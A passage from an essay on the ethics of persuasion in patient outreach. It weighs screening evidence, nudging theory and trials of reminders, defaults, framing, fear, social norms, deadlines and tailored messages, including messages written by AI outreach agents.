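The main dispute about breast screening concerns overdiagnosis. Understanding Uncertainty's *A visualisation of the information in NHS Breast Cancer Screening leaflet* shows figures from an older leaflet of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), for women who are screened every three years from 50 to 70 and followed up to age 80. Scaled up to 1,000 women, 15 die of breast cancer with screening and 20 without it. Screening also leads to 15 women being treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates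 are low in mammography screening* reports a later study of more than 57,000 women in the NHS programme, which put overdiagnosis at only 3 per 1,000. The two estimates come from different methods, so the comparison is rough. If screening prevents five deaths per 1,000 women, as in the leaflet, the leaflet's estimate implies three women treated needlessly for each life saved, and the later estimate implies fewer than one.

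Two women could reasonably disagree about whether saving one life justifies three needless treatments. Better data would narrow the range of estimates, but each woman would still have to decide how to weigh the two outcomes.

### The Danish argument

Denmark books mammography appointments for women before they have replied. Its health authority also encourages attendance in its leaflets, and the participation rate serves as a measure of the programme's quality. In 2012, Thomas Ploug, Søren Holm and John Brodersen asked whether libertarian paternalism could justify this influence. That is Thaler and Sunstein's theory of when nudging is acceptable: an institution may steer people if they stay free to refuse and the steering makes them better off as they themselves would judge it. Ploug, Holm and Brodersen concluded that the Danish programme fails this test. The argument can be reconstructed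 like this:

1. The theory permits steering a woman towards screening only if attending makes her better off by her own standards.
2. Mammography saves a few of the women who attend and harms some others, and for most it changes nothing.
3. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how a woman weighs a small chance of avoiding death from breast cancer against a chance of needless treatment.
4. Women weigh these differently, and the programme hasn't asked them.
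5. So the programme can't claim that steering every invited woman towards attendance makes each of them better off by her own standards.

The argument doesn't require mammography to be a bad idea. It targets the nudger's claim to know what each woman would want.

Nudgers have been confidently wrong before about whether a recommended option helps patients. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes how some behavioural scientists recommended stressing losses to get women to examine their own breasts every month. Randomised trials then found no evidence that self-examination reduced deaths from breast cancer, but did find that it led to extra biopsies.

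The best reply is that nearly all women might choose screening if they knew the facts, so a pre-booked appointment would suit them. A Danish poll that Gram and colleagues discuss provides some evidence for this, as people learned more about mammography screening and remained just as willing to take part. But Gram and colleagues think many women explain the harms away. When interviewers asked Olivia, aged 53, about a figure showing that 86 of 99 cone biopsies (removals of tissue from the cervix) after cervical screening were overtreatment, she said it was lovely that so few of the women had cancer.

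Olivia may have misunderstood the figure, or she may have understood it and not minded, since some people would happily accept an unnecessary biopsy in exchange for reassurance. Gram and colleagues conclude that informed choice in screening exists in theory rather than in practice. That conclusion is too strong for their evidence, which is mostly interview studies, several by the same researchers, gathered without a systematic search. It would also be a strange reason to let a health authority decide for people.

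Ploug, Holm and Brodersen propose that programmes enhance liberty instead, by helping a woman make her own choice rather than steering her towards attendance. A letter could ask for a decision, replace the pre-booked time with the numbers, and make "no" as easy to send as "yes". The programme would remind women who haven't answered and stop reminding those who have declined. Ploug and Holm later suggested that nudging and informed consent are each valuable in different domains. An outreach agent might apply this by nudging Ellen to read her preparation instructions, but not nudging her on whether to have the procedure.

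### When low uptake isn't a decision

A programme that waits for patients to make a considered decision will lose those who forget, can't afford a day off work, have no car, or keep putting off the test because they fear the result. Poorer patients face more of these obstacles. A letter with two columns of figures also works best for people who have time to read it and are comfortable with numbers.

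*Informed Choice and Nudging in Mammography Screening* (Solbjør and Willis, 2021) describes a contrast that suggests how much the obstacles matter. Scandinavian women receive an appointment with the invitation, and participation is above 75% in Norway and 83% in Denmark. Australian women have to book for themselves, and about 55% take part. The countries differ in other ways, so booking may explain only some of the gap. Even so, many Australian women would probably be glad to go but never get round to booking. Charlotte, aged 57, told Danish interviewers, "When you receive that letter, you just do it," and there are probably other Danish women who also go without making a decision.

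Balanced information may have unequal effects. In a randomised trial, *Effect of an information leaflet on breast cancer screening participation*, a leaflet on benefits and risks made no difference to participation overall but lowered it in an area of low socioeconomic status. Women there may have weighed the harms and declined, or the leaflet may have confused or frightened women who would have wanted to go. Researchers would have to ask the women what they had understood, because participation figures can't distinguish these explanations.

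This reply is right about obstacles, but it justifies less persuasion than its supporters may hope. Reminders, free tests, evening appointments and lifts to the clinic deal with forgetting, cost and distance without trying to change what a patient believes. Fear is harder to address. Explaining sedation may calm someone who dreads the procedure, but trying to overcome a patient's fear of a diagnosis by making them even more afraid of dying leaves them worse placed to decide. Poorer patients can also suffer more from the harms, because they are more likely to lose pay for follow-up visits or to struggle with the bills. Concern for them is a reason to remove obstacles first and to explain harms in plainer language, but not to leave the harms out.

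### Tests for persuasion

In 2012, John Rossi and Michael Yudell observed that people in public health largely assume that persuasion is ethically defensible. A well-known framework that James Childress and colleagues published in 2002 puts the burden of proof on the persuader. It sets five conditions for a public health measure that infringes on something like autonomy. Applied to patient outreach, they become:

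- **Effectiveness.** The message will probably improve health. More bookings aren't enough.
- **Proportionality.** The probable benefit outweighs the loss of control over the decision.
- **Necessity.** Nothing less objectionable would do the job, such as a plain reminder or a cheaper test.
- **Least infringement.** If persuasion is necessary, the sender uses the mildest form that works.
- **Public justification.** The sender can explain and defend the method to the people it affects.

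Tom's text fails the necessity test because nobody tried sending him the injury figures. Public justification matters especially in government-sponsored campaigns, which Ruth Faden examined in a 1987 article, because citizens pay for them and they carry the state's authority. A private contractor can avoid this condition most easily, because patients never see its rules for choosing messages.

Proportionality is harder to satisfy in cancer screening than in infection control. A quarantine restricts one person to protect others, but a mammogram campaign presses a woman to be screened for her own benefit, so the sender can't argue that other people's safety outweighs her reluctance.

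In *Nudging in Screening*, Hofmann and Stanak review 109 publications and offer guidance specific to screening. They recommend that programmes be open about nudging, match its strength to the balance of benefit and harm, and take special care where experts dispute the evidence. They also recommend checking a nudge's effects in each setting, since an opt-out design can lower attendance in some cultures. Their clearest case for strong influence is newborn screening for phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder, because early treatment greatly helps affected children and experts widely agree on the benefit. Some places make the test compulsory.

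Other programmes are far too weak to justify nudging. Hofmann and Stanak suggest toning down the nudging in these programmes. One could argue for ending them instead, but Hofmann and Stanak point out that this would rule out many current programmes, which are hard to abolish. They think nudges should make people "better choosers" as well as raise attendance.

Hofmann and Stanak cite figures on breast screening from three countries. In Germany and England, where programmes used nudges, attendance reached about 50% and 70% respectively, but only 2–4% of women understood the benefit. In Russia, where programmes didn't nudge women, fewer attended but 18% understood it. Hofmann and Stanak suggest that nudging may have reduced women's understanding. The countries also have different health systems and schools, so the figures can't establish that, but they do show that attendance can be high even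 when few women understand the benefit.

The weak point in the guidance is the "benefit-harm ratio", because there is no single value that an expert can look up. For breast screening, the two estimates of overdiagnosis give very different ratios, and neither includes how much a particular woman minds needless surgery. A health system can use the ratio to judge when to be cautious, but not to determine what she should choose.

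It is therefore a mistake to approve a persuasive style for AI outreach once and use it for every service. A platform that handles twenty services needs separate limits on persuasion for each, and a way to tighten them when the evidence changes. The evidence on breast screening, for example, could change in 2027 or 2028, when the University of Oxford expects the first mortality results from AgeX, an English trial.

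### How balanced are invitations now?

It would be unfair to compare AI messages with an ideal leaflet that nobody sends. Kolthoff, Hestbech and colleagues, in *Do invitations for cervical screening provide sufficient information to enable informed choice?*, checked official invitations against a list of 23 items about benefits, harms and the risks of cervical cancer. The median was 4 items out of 23, according to Gram and colleagues' account. About one in three mentioned harms such as false positives or overdiagnosis, and one in twelve put a number on them. (Gram and colleagues describe this as a review of 12 countries, but the study's own abstract lists 10.)

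Newer materials aren't much better. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe* (Kerschner, Harlfinger and colleagues, 2026) rated 182 official websites and brochures from 26 countries. On average, the materials met 25.7% of the criteria for supporting an informed decision. Only 15.4% presented the benefits adequately, and only 13.2% did so for the harms. Just 34 stated clearly that their purpose was to help people make an informed choice.

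"Adequately" is a demanding standard here because it requires absolute numbers for people who are screened and people who aren't. A brochure that describes overdiagnosis only in words would not meet it. Kerschner and colleagues note that nobody knows what score is high enough for an informed decision in practice. Their results still show that the typical official brochure leaves out the figures a reader would need, although almost 79% of the materials used neutral language.

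An AI message can therefore match current practice and still be poor. If it leaves out the same information and also pressures the patient, it will be worse than the brochure it replaces. Its designers could also do better quite easily, because an outreach agent has room for numbers that won't fit in a letter and can explain them again if the patient is confused. It can describe overdiagnosis without technical terms, as the audio version of NHS England's *Your guide to NHS breast screening* does when it warns that "you may get treatment for a non-life-threatening cancer". A sender can also acknowledge this harm while supporting screening. Breast Cancer UK (2026) supports the NHS programme and calls overdiagnosis one of its most significant harms.

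### Four cases

These considerations permit different amounts of persuasion for different kinds of care.

| | Outreach may | Outreach should not |
|---|---|---|
| Measles vaccine | Recommend it strongly, pre-book it and send repeated reminders | Hide side effects or shame parents |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | Recommend it, post a kit and send a few reminders | Leave out what follows a positive result |
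| PSA test | Ask the man to make a decision and give him figures for both options | Pre-book the test or press him to have it |
| Drug stopped because of side effects | Ask what happened and offer a clinician | Treat the patient as someone who forgot |

Pressure is most justified for the measles vaccine because other people are at risk. Babies too young for the vaccine depend on the children around them being immune, and they have no say in what other parents decide. Serious side effects are rare, so the vaccine is also good for the child who gets it. The argument about protecting others doesn't apply to tetanus, which doesn't spread from person to person, so a message about a tetanus booster has to rely on the benefit to the patient.

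A stool test protects only the person who takes it, but it is painless, and anyone who doesn't want it can leave the kit unused. The harms begin with a positive result, which usually leads to a colonoscopy and is often a false alarm. Patients should learn this before they return the sample. The message should also give figures for stool tests, since NordICC tested colonoscopy. MetroHealth's reminders, described in the first section, went to adults whose doctor had already ordered the test. This makes the reminders easier to defend, although a doctor's order doesn't prove that the patient agreed.

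Two well-informed men can make opposite choices about the PSA test because one is willing to risk its harms and the other isn't. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making for prostate specific antigen* (Wheeler, Szymanski and colleagues, 2011) was written when trials disagreed about whether the test significantly reduced deaths. Longer follow-up has since strengthened the case that it prevents some, but testing can still lead to incontinence or impotence from treating a cancer that might never have mattered. Outreach can properly seek no more than a decision, so if a man makes an informed choice not to be tested, the campaign should count that as a success and stop writing to him.

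A patient who stops taking a drug knows why, but the sender of a refill reminder doesn't. Suppose a woman stops taking her statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, because her legs ache. A cheerful reminder treats her as if she forgot, and a second one suggests that nobody is listening. In a useful message, the sender asks whether she has stopped and why, then offers her a pharmacist or doctor who can find out if the statin is to blame, lower the dose or try another drug. The clinician may well argue for treatment after hearing her answer, but an outreach agent instructed to overcome hesitation would be disputing her account of her own symptoms. If stopping a drug suddenly is dangerous, the sender should tell the patient at once.

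## Reminders, defaults, social norms, fear and omission

Most patient outreach uses a fairly small set of techniques. One can judge each by how much it raises uptake and how well it does on the four questions about truth, visibility, refusal and whose interest selects it. Trials that measured what patients actually did mostly don't show the conflict many people would expect between these two judgements, in which a health system that gives up manipulation has to accept fewer screened patients. A Danish trial does seem to support that expectation.

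### Seven pamphlets about an invented disease

For *The impact of influences in a medical screening programme invitation* (Jauernik, Rahbek and colleagues, 2023), two interviewers approached people in libraries, parks and town squares in and around Copenhagen in the summer of 2017. They handed out a pamphlet about screening for cytoliosis and told everyone that this life-threatening disease was fictional. The researchers invented it so that existing fear of cancer wouldn't affect the answers. They gave it the same incidence and death rate as bowel cancer and took part of the text from Denmark's bowel screening pamphlet, but made the harms somewhat worse to balance them better against the benefits.

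Each person received one of seven versions of the pamphlet at random. One was neutral, five each added a single influence that the researchers had found in real invitations, and the last combined all five. People had to answer yes or no to whether they would take part if the disease were real. The interviewers then asked whether the pamphlet was helping them make their own choice or directing them towards the choice it promoted. Anyone who felt directed had to say which part gave that impression. The analysis covered 589 people.

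| Pamphlet | Would take part | Felt directed | Identified the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.8% | 27.7% | – |
| Relative risk figures | 49.3% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Harms left out, benefits stressed | 66.7% | 38.7% | 22.7% |
| Pre-booked appointment | 39.2% | 33.8% | 4.1% |
| Official recommendation | 46.0% | 35.1% | 8.1% |
| Fear | 52.7% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| All five combined | 80.0% | 40.0% | 29.3% |

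After adjusting for age, education and similar differences, Jauernik and colleagues found reliable differences from the neutral version for only three others: the one with missing harms, the one using fear, and the one combining all five. Misrepresenting the harms more than doubled the share who said yes. About 35 in every 100 readers would apparently accept this programme after reading the slanted version but decline it after reading the balanced one.

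Between 60% and 78% of the people who got a slanted pamphlet thought it was helping them make their own choice, but so did 72% of those who got the neutral one. The question was therefore a poor way to detect whether people had noticed any steering. Asking them to identify the influence was a better test, and most people couldn't. Only 3 of the 69 people who read the relative risk figures identified it.

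People who felt directed had less than half the odds of agreeing to take part that other readers had. A general distrust of pamphlets could explain this, rather than any protection that comes from noticing an influence, because those who blamed the wrong passage were about as unwilling as those who found the right one. The interviewers also asked about steering only after people had given their answer, and Jauernik and colleagues point out that someone who has just said yes may not want to admit that a pamphlet swayed them.

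The trial measured only intentions, which are a poor guide to attendance. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested messages about Covid boosters on 1,774 people online. Extra information about the booster, and praise for having had earlier doses, made people more willing to get one. When the researchers sent the same messages to patients in Los Angeles, neither did detectably better than a plain reminder. In another vaccine trial, *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, some nudges raised intentions, but none detectably raised vaccinations.

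The result is therefore no reason to expect that leaving out the harms would double attendance at a real clinic. It still matters because it shows that many readers would have used the missing information to decide.

### Reminders and easier booking

A reminder might read, "We haven't received your stool test yet. If you need a new kit, call this number." This message helps people who forgot and has little effect on what anyone believes.

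*Behaviorally Informed Text Messaging to Promote Colon Cancer Screening* (Korostoff-Larsson, King and colleagues, 2026) compared text and phone reminders among 1,275 patients at a Brooklyn clinic network that serves many people on low incomes. A clinician had just ordered a stool test for each patient, and the kit was free. One group got up to three automated texts, on days 2, 5 and 8, while the other was due one phone call from a nurse on day 8. By day 21, 58.9% of the text group and 49.8% of the call group had completed the test.

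The texts probably did better largely because they were more likely to reach patients. Nurses spoke to only 46% of the patients who still needed a call, while 94.5% of the texts were delivered. The trial compared three texts with one call, so it can't show whether the wording helped. Some of the benefit also came from speed, since the gap between the groups shrank from 14 percentage points on day 14 to nine on day 21.

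Reminders have also helped when added to an otherwise identical programme. Mehta, Nadella and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Interventions Improve Mailed Colorectal Cancer Screening Among Overdue Patients*, posted stool tests to 5,244 patients in Pennsylvania. Completion was 21.2% with text messages and 14.6% without. A reminder letter, tested separately in the same trial, raised completion from 15.5% to 20.3%.

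Effects on vaccination are usually smaller. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022), texts to Walmart customers raised flu vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Reminders raised Covid booster uptake by 1.05 points in a trial with 3.66 million customers of the pharmacy chain CVS, reported in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024). Letters sent through the Danish government's electronic mail system had a much larger effect among younger and middle-aged people with diabetes, raising flu vaccination by 7 to 11 points (*Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake*).

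A booking link goes further than a reminder because it also saves the patient a phone call. Saccardo and colleagues found that a link to one pharmacy chain increased booster uptake by about half a percentage point more than a link to a list of many pharmacies. Having fewer options may have made booking easier, but the link also sent business to one company. A health system that uses such a link should be able to explain why it chose that company.

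Reminders do well on all four questions if patients can stop them. The three Brooklyn texts included instructions for getting help or a new kit, but none for declining. In Pennsylvania, patients could reply PLAN, DONE, COLO (for a colonoscopy) or MISSING, but Mehta and colleagues list no reply for someone who had decided against the test. Adding NO would take little work and would spare patients and senders the later reminders.

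### Mailed kits and pre-booked appointments

*Nudging to increase the uptake of cancer screening* (Pūce and Silkāne, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of interventions that researchers had described as nudges. Reminders and information usually added a few percentage points to uptake or made no detectable difference. The largest gains came from changing the decision itself, for example by making screening cheaper or easier to arrange.

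The two largest gains need careful interpretation. At Japanese workplaces, 21.2% of employees took a test for hepatitis viruses, which can cause liver cancer, after a standard reminder. A simpler reminder that highlighted the discounted price raised this to 37.1%. Also waiving the employees' 612-yen charge, a few dollars, raised it to 86.3%. Pūce and Silkāne count the free test as a nudge because the sum was small, but it could equally be called a price cut. In Latvia, a call centre offered women a specific appointment without waiting for an invitation letter. Cervical screening rose from 24% to 78% within two years, but there was no control group. The review found no study of a true default, in which patients are included unless they opt out, so its results can't establish how well pre-booking works.

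Trials of mailed stool tests provide better evidence. One of the Pennsylvania practices had more eligible patients than the laboratory could handle, so Mehta and colleagues picked half of them at random. In that half, 26.3% completed some form of bowel screening within four months, compared with 8.2% of the others. A programme in North Carolina raised screening from 9.7% to 30.0%, according to *Time to Follow-Up Colonoscopy After Positive Fecal Immunochemical Test*. The gain in rural Oregon was smaller, at 7.3 percentage points, according to *Mailed Outreach and Patient Navigation for Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Coronado, Petrik and colleagues, 2025). These programmes combined the kit with other help, such as reminders or staff who guided patients to a follow-up colonoscopy, so the gains can't be attributed to the kit alone.

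Jauernik and colleagues cite a Norwegian cervical screening trial in which about 1.9 times as many women attended within six months if they got a pre-booked appointment rather than a mailed reminder. In their own trial, pre-booking was the weakest of the five influences. They suggest that people couldn't relate to opting out of a programme that didn't exist.

Making care easier doesn't always help. CVS offered some customers a free return ride to the pharmacy, which worked no better than a reminder alone, although both behavioural scientists and members of the public had expected it to beat the other reminders. All of these customers had been vaccinated before, so most of them probably knew how to get to a pharmacy. In Pennsylvania, an attractive blue box branded by the health system cost about $4 more than an envelope and had no effect. A health system therefore has to find out which obstacle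 is stopping people before spending money to remove one.

### Do defaults exploit inertia?

Some women attend a pre-booked appointment only because they never got round to cancelling it. One could object that it is no better for the health system to get what it wants through their inertia than through their fear.

Defenders reply that inertia also stops some women from booking for themselves. That is true, but the fact that inertia is unavoidable doesn't excuse every use of it.

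Inertia alone can't do much to get people screened. A worker whose employer enrols her in a pension by default saves money without doing anything, but a patient has to go and have a mammogram. Mailed kits are the clearest case, since people can leave them in a drawer. About three quarters of the Pennsylvania patients in the split practice hadn't had any screening four months after their kit was posted.

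An appointment is harder to ignore because missing one can feel rude and some clinics charge for it. This is pressure more than inertia, and the sender can reduce it by accepting a one-word cancellation, charging no fee and not automatically booking another appointment.

The objection also depends on who the additional attenders are. Pre-booking helps people like Ellen, who had decided to go and kept forgetting, but it works against people who would have declined after reading about the harms. The Norwegian attendance figures don't show which group is larger. In Copenhagen, pre-booking hardly changed what people said they wanted, which fits the explanation that most additional attenders are like Ellen, but an imaginary appointment has little influence on people. A programme could find out by asking attenders what they knew beforehand and whether they were glad to have gone.

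Pre-booking is therefore much easier to defend for a measles vaccine than for mammography. A sender can instead suggest a time, which leaves no appointment to cancel if the patient ignores the message. One of CVS's most successful messages read, "How would Tuesday at 2:00 PM at 1 Main Street work?" The day, time and place matched the customer's last vaccination there. It raised booster uptake by 1.20 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for the basic reminder.

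A message can also ask patients to answer yes or no. Pūce and Silkāne describe a trial in Malta that did this for stool tests. People who chose yes affirmed that they wanted to reduce their risk of cancer, while those who chose no had to accept that later treatment might be more difficult. Participation rose by 3.4 points among men, with no detectable rise among women. Asking for a decision is a good idea, but this wording makes it harder to say no. "Yes, send me a kit" and "No, thank you" would be fairer.

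Even a list of appointments can steer people. In a British online experiment in the same review, 25.3% of women chose an appointment with a female practitioner when it was the only one offered, and 49.3% chose the female practitioner when the list also included a man. If both appointments exist, the patient loses nothing by seeing both listed. A clinic that listed a man with no free appointments, purely to make the woman look better, would be deceiving the patient.

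### Gain, loss and fear

"Screening can find cancer early, when it is easier to treat" is a gain frame, because it describes what the reader gains by acting. "Without screening, a cancer may go unnoticed until it is harder to treat" is a loss frame for much the same fact. Writers on persuasion have argued for decades about which frame works better.

For ordinary outreach, the choice between gain and loss framing may hardly matter. Maltz, Rashkovich and colleagues (2024), in *The Framing Effect of Digital Textual Messages on Uptake Rates*, tested several framings with 113,048 members of an Israeli health organisation. Pūce and Silkāne report no detectable increase in check-ups over neutral wording from gain framing, loss framing, a doctor's recommendation or an appeal to personal responsibility. Gain and loss framing are both acceptable if accurate, but a sender has no good reason to choose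 the more worrying one if it doesn't work better.

Many framed messages aren't very accurate, though. One of the Brooklyn texts told patients that the test "can save your life!" It could save the life of anyone who takes it, but it will do so for very few. Pūce and Silkāne give "Mortality rate is 40% if not detected early" as an example of a loss frame. This figure applies to people who have the cancer, and almost nobody reading the message does. A reader who isn't told how rare the cancer is could easily think skipping the test carries a 40% chance of death.

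Fear appeals go further than loss frames because they try to make the reader afraid, as Tom's text did. In Copenhagen, the fear pamphlet raised willingness from 31.8% to 52.7%, but there is less evidence that fear changes what patients do. The closest example among the vaccine trials is a CVS message telling customers that their county had significant Covid transmission and, in some cases, how it ranked nationally. It raised booster uptake by 1.11 percentage points, about 0.1 more than the basic reminder.

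The CVS message was also much more respectful than the text Tom received. It gave customers a fact about their area that they could check, the danger was current, and a booster would reduce it. A warning can be fair if it states the size of the risk and how the care would affect it, and leaves the person time to think. Tom's text didn't state the size of the risk or leave him time to think.

### Social norms

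A message such as "Most people your age have had this test" can influence people's decisions. They may take other people's behaviour as evidence that the test is sensible, or they may not want to be different.

In an Italian trial of bowel screening that Pūce and Silkāne review, 5.3% of people took part after a standard letter, compared with 8.2% when the letter added that only a minority of people had failed to participate. But in an American trial, information that included a social norm in favour of stool testing had no detectable effect.

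A British online experiment shows how much wording can matter. Of the people told nothing about how many others had the test, 7.8% intended to have it. Telling people that 43% had it made no reliable difference, but "nearly half" raised intentions to 14.3% and "a large number" raised them to 12.5%. All three descriptions are arguably true. But a sender who knows the exact figure and uses a vague phrase instead because readers respond better to it is probably relying on them to imagine a higher number.

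A norm should be true, recent and about a group the patient would recognise, and the sender should give the figure. Even then, it may be weak evidence. If most Danish women attend mammography because the health authority booked it for them, high attendance doesn't show that most of them weighed the harms and decided to go. A norm is also a poor argument for a PSA test, since other men's choices don't show how much Tom would mind becoming incontinent. Senders also tend to mention norms only when they help, so a campaign with 20% attendance is unlikely to include that figure in its letters.

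### "Reserved for you"

In autumn 2020, researchers tested 19 texts on 47,306 American patients with upcoming doctor's appointments. According to *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021), the texts raised flu vaccination by an average of 5% in relative terms. The best one reminded patients twice and told them that a flu shot was reserved for them. This wording may make the dose feel like the patient's own and suggest that someone has gone to some trouble.

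*Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) tested the phrase "reserved for you" separately, using patients from the same project over a longer period. One group read "A flu shot has been reserved for you", and another read that flu shots would be available. The vaccination rate was 34.6% with the "reserved" wording and 33.2% with the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Among patients who got no text, it was 31.3%. Among Black patients, 30.4% of those who read "reserved" got the vaccine, compared with 32.4% of those who got no text. That difference could also be chance, but it is no evidence that the phrase helped them.

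Later trials only partly supported the idea. In the Walmart trial, the most effective of 22 texts said a flu shot was "waiting for you", a result neither experts nor laypeople had predicted. Saccardo and colleagues found that booster messages with "claim your dose" did about 0.8 points better than messages without it. But these messages also differed in other ways, and in the planned comparison, adding the phrase and a booking link to a doctor's recommendation made no detectable difference. The CVS trial can't show whether "waiting for you" works, because every message used it.

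Telling patients that a flu shot is "reserved" for them is honest if it is literally true, for example if the clinic has set aside a dose under their name. If the clinic just has plenty of vaccine, "reserved" is false, and a considerate patient may worry that refusing would waste a dose. "We have flu shots available at your appointment tomorrow" is true and might lower uptake by a percentage point, or not at all.

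### A clinician's recommendation

"Dr Shah recommends this test for you" can be an excellent reason to have a test if Dr Shah has considered this particular patient. If the software adds the sentence to every text, the accurate version is "Doctors at this clinic recommend this test for most people your age."

The Brooklyn clinics told patients, "Your provider is waiting to receive your colon cancer stool screening test." Korostoff-Larsson and colleagues explain that this was meant to make patients feel accountable. Few of the clinicians were probably waiting in any ordinary sense, so the text pressed patients with a claim that was probably untrue. Mehta and colleagues created a similar sense of obligation by reminding patients that their doctor and health system had sent the kit free of charge. That was true, but the patients owed nothing in return because they hadn't asked for the kit.

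Automation also makes it easy to misrepresent who is writing. In a flu vaccination trial in Los Angeles, described in *Effect of Personalized Messages Sent by a Health System’s Patient Portal*, patients got a notification of "A message from your doctor". The system had generated the message, and the study's statisticians had assigned each patient a version. One of the CVS texts was worded as if it came from the pharmacy team at the customer's usual branch, although it was part of a national campaign.

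Naming a clinician in a text adds little to its effect. In one of two British trials of cervical screening texts that Pūce and Silkāne review, 38.4% of women attended after a text naming their doctor's practice as the source, 38.1% after a standard text, and 34.4% without a text. The CVS text from the "pharmacy team" outperformed the basic reminder by about 0.1 points. In Los Angeles, a booster text with a doctor's recommendation worked better than no text, but adding the recommendation to a message that already had "claim your dose" and a booking link made no detectable difference. A health system can therefore describe the recommendation accurately without expecting many fewer patients to respond.

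### Deadlines, true and false

A deadline stops people from putting a task off indefinitely. It also implies that something will change when it passes, and this has to be true. "The mobile screening van leaves on Friday" is useful information if the van does leave on Friday.

On day 8, the Brooklyn clinics texted patients that their stool test was "due tomorrow". But the trial counted tests until day 21, and the laboratory processed 30 more tests from the text group in the third week alone. The clinics had chosen the date as a target, and patients who missed it could still be tested. A patient who read the text two days late might have thrown away a usable kit.

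An honest deadline can work too. *Increasing uptake of FIT colorectal screening* is the protocol for a Scottish trial that tested suggested deadlines of one, two and four weeks for returning a stool test. Korostoff-Larsson and colleagues report that the two-week suggestion raised returns by two percentage points. A message could read, "Please try to return it within two weeks. We'll still accept it after that." This wording gives people a date to plan around without misleading them.

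Claims that a vaccine is urgent are often partly true. The Los Angeles flu messages warned that "time is running out to maximize the benefit of your flu vaccine". It is better to be vaccinated before flu spreads than afterwards, so the warning makes sense in October. If an automated campaign repeated it every week until March, the warning would eventually become a slogan, no longer tied to when vaccination helps most.

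### Relative risk and missing harms

"Screening cuts your risk of dying by 30%" can be accurate and still make a small benefit look large, as with the NordICC figures. In the Copenhagen study, relative risk figures were, along with pre-booking, the hardest influence to spot, probably because the sentence contains nothing to object to. Relative figures raised willingness to 49.3%, although the increase was uncertain after adjustment. If absolute numbers persuade fewer people, the relative figure probably misled some of those it persuaded.

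An omission is even harder to see. "The test is free, takes five minutes and could find cancer early" may be entirely true, but it leaves out that a positive result usually leads to a colonoscopy. The three Brooklyn texts also left this out, though some patients may have heard it from the clinician who ordered the test or the nurse who explained how to do it.

Korostoff-Larsson and colleagues estimate that switching from calls to texts would produce 48 more completed tests a month across the network. About 2.2 of these would be abnormal, or about 26 a year, and would reveal one or two cancers annually. Some of the other patients would have growths worth removing, but others would have a colonoscopy without benefit.

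Leaving this out can also defeat the purpose of the test. In Pennsylvania, 46 of the 938 patients who returned a kit tested positive, and only 28 of them had a colonoscopy within eight months. Some of the others may have been unable to arrange one, and some may never have wanted one.

Even a short text can mention harms, though senders may say it lacks the room. It can include "If the result is positive, you'll usually need a colonoscopy" and a link to the figures. If even that doesn't fit, the sender can use the text to ask whether the patient would like to hear about the test, and explain it properly afterwards.

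### What honest outreach costs

Outreach can usually raise uptake without manipulation. In the trials described here, mailing a kit, with reminders and other help, raised uptake by 7 to 20 percentage points, and text reminders raised it by roughly 1 to 7. Specific phrases, when tested separately, usually added about one point or had no detectable effect. These comparisons are rough because the trials covered different kinds of care and different populations. A health system that copies these methods may also see smaller gains. Pūce and Silkāne cite an analysis in which nudges raised the desired behaviour by 8.7 points in academic studies but only 1.4 points in large government trials.

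Giving patients more information doesn't necessarily reduce uptake either. In the American trial that found no effect of social norms, 39% of patients who saw a decision aid with figures on bowel screening were screened, compared with 27% of those who got only basic information. Some may have been more willing to be screened once they knew what they were agreeing to.

For other kinds of care, honesty will reduce uptake. The Copenhagen trial suggests that many people would decline a programme with substantial harms if they knew about the harms. As with the PSA test, those informed refusals should count as successes for a campaign, even if a manager sees them as a loss.

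## Tailoring a message to the person

Most of the trials in the last section sent the same words to everyone in a group, but software picked Tom's alarming text to suit his record. Tailoring means fitting a message to data about its recipient. It used to be expensive because someone had to write every version, but a language model can write a separate letter for each of 100,000 patients.

People use the word "tailoring" both for considerate changes, such as translating a leaflet into Spanish, and for working out who is easiest to frighten.

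### Four kinds of tailoring

The simplest kind of tailoring fits a message to the patient's language and reading level. A sender can also address practical barriers, for example by listing evening appointments for someone who works days. A message can respond to concerns or values the patient has stated about the decision, such as a fear of sedation. Software can also tailor to traits or momentary states that it infers from records or behaviour. It guesses that someone is anxious, lonely or upset right now, and picks the wording that works best on such people.

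A useful test for tailoring is whether the fact about the patient changes what she has reason to do, or only how she will react. If a patient has no car, a clinic on his bus route is a better option for him. A colonoscopy is no more useful to an easily frightened patient than to a calmer one with the same risk, but a frightening text will work better on him. Writing in the patient's language passes the test in a slightly different way, by letting her read the reasons she needs to weigh.

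Tom's fearfulness is a vulnerability in this situation. A vulnerability is any feature of a person or their circumstances that makes an influence work better on them without giving them a better reason to go along with it. It can be lasting, like difficulty with numbers, or temporary, like tiredness after a sleepless night. Nearly everyone has some vulnerabilities, so a policy that protects only listed groups, such as the very old, will miss most of these vulnerabilities. A sender exploits a vulnerability by choosing a technique because it works on that weakness.

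All four kinds of tailoring can help patients or exploit them:

| Fitted to | Helps the patient | Exploits a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Language and reading level | Explains overdiagnosis in short sentences | Gives only relative risks to people who struggle with figures |
| Practical barriers | Lists clinics on the patient's bus route | Offers a lift "only if you book tonight" to someone with no other way to get there |
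| Stated concerns and values | Answers her question about sedation | Tells a patient who mentioned her grandchildren that they may grow up without her |
| Inferred traits or states | Offers a call from a nurse to someone who seems distressed | Sends the alarming version to people whom software scores as anxious |

Some kinds of tailoring are riskier than others. A message that includes a bus timetable becomes exploitative only if someone adds a trick. A learning system that tailors messages to inferred traits can become exploitative without anyone adding one, because it selects whatever predicts a booking, and many things that predict a booking are not reasons to book. Tailoring to a patient's stated concerns falls in between. A patient who asks about sedation is inviting an answer, but one who mentions her grandchildren to a nurse probably isn't offering them as material for a campaign.

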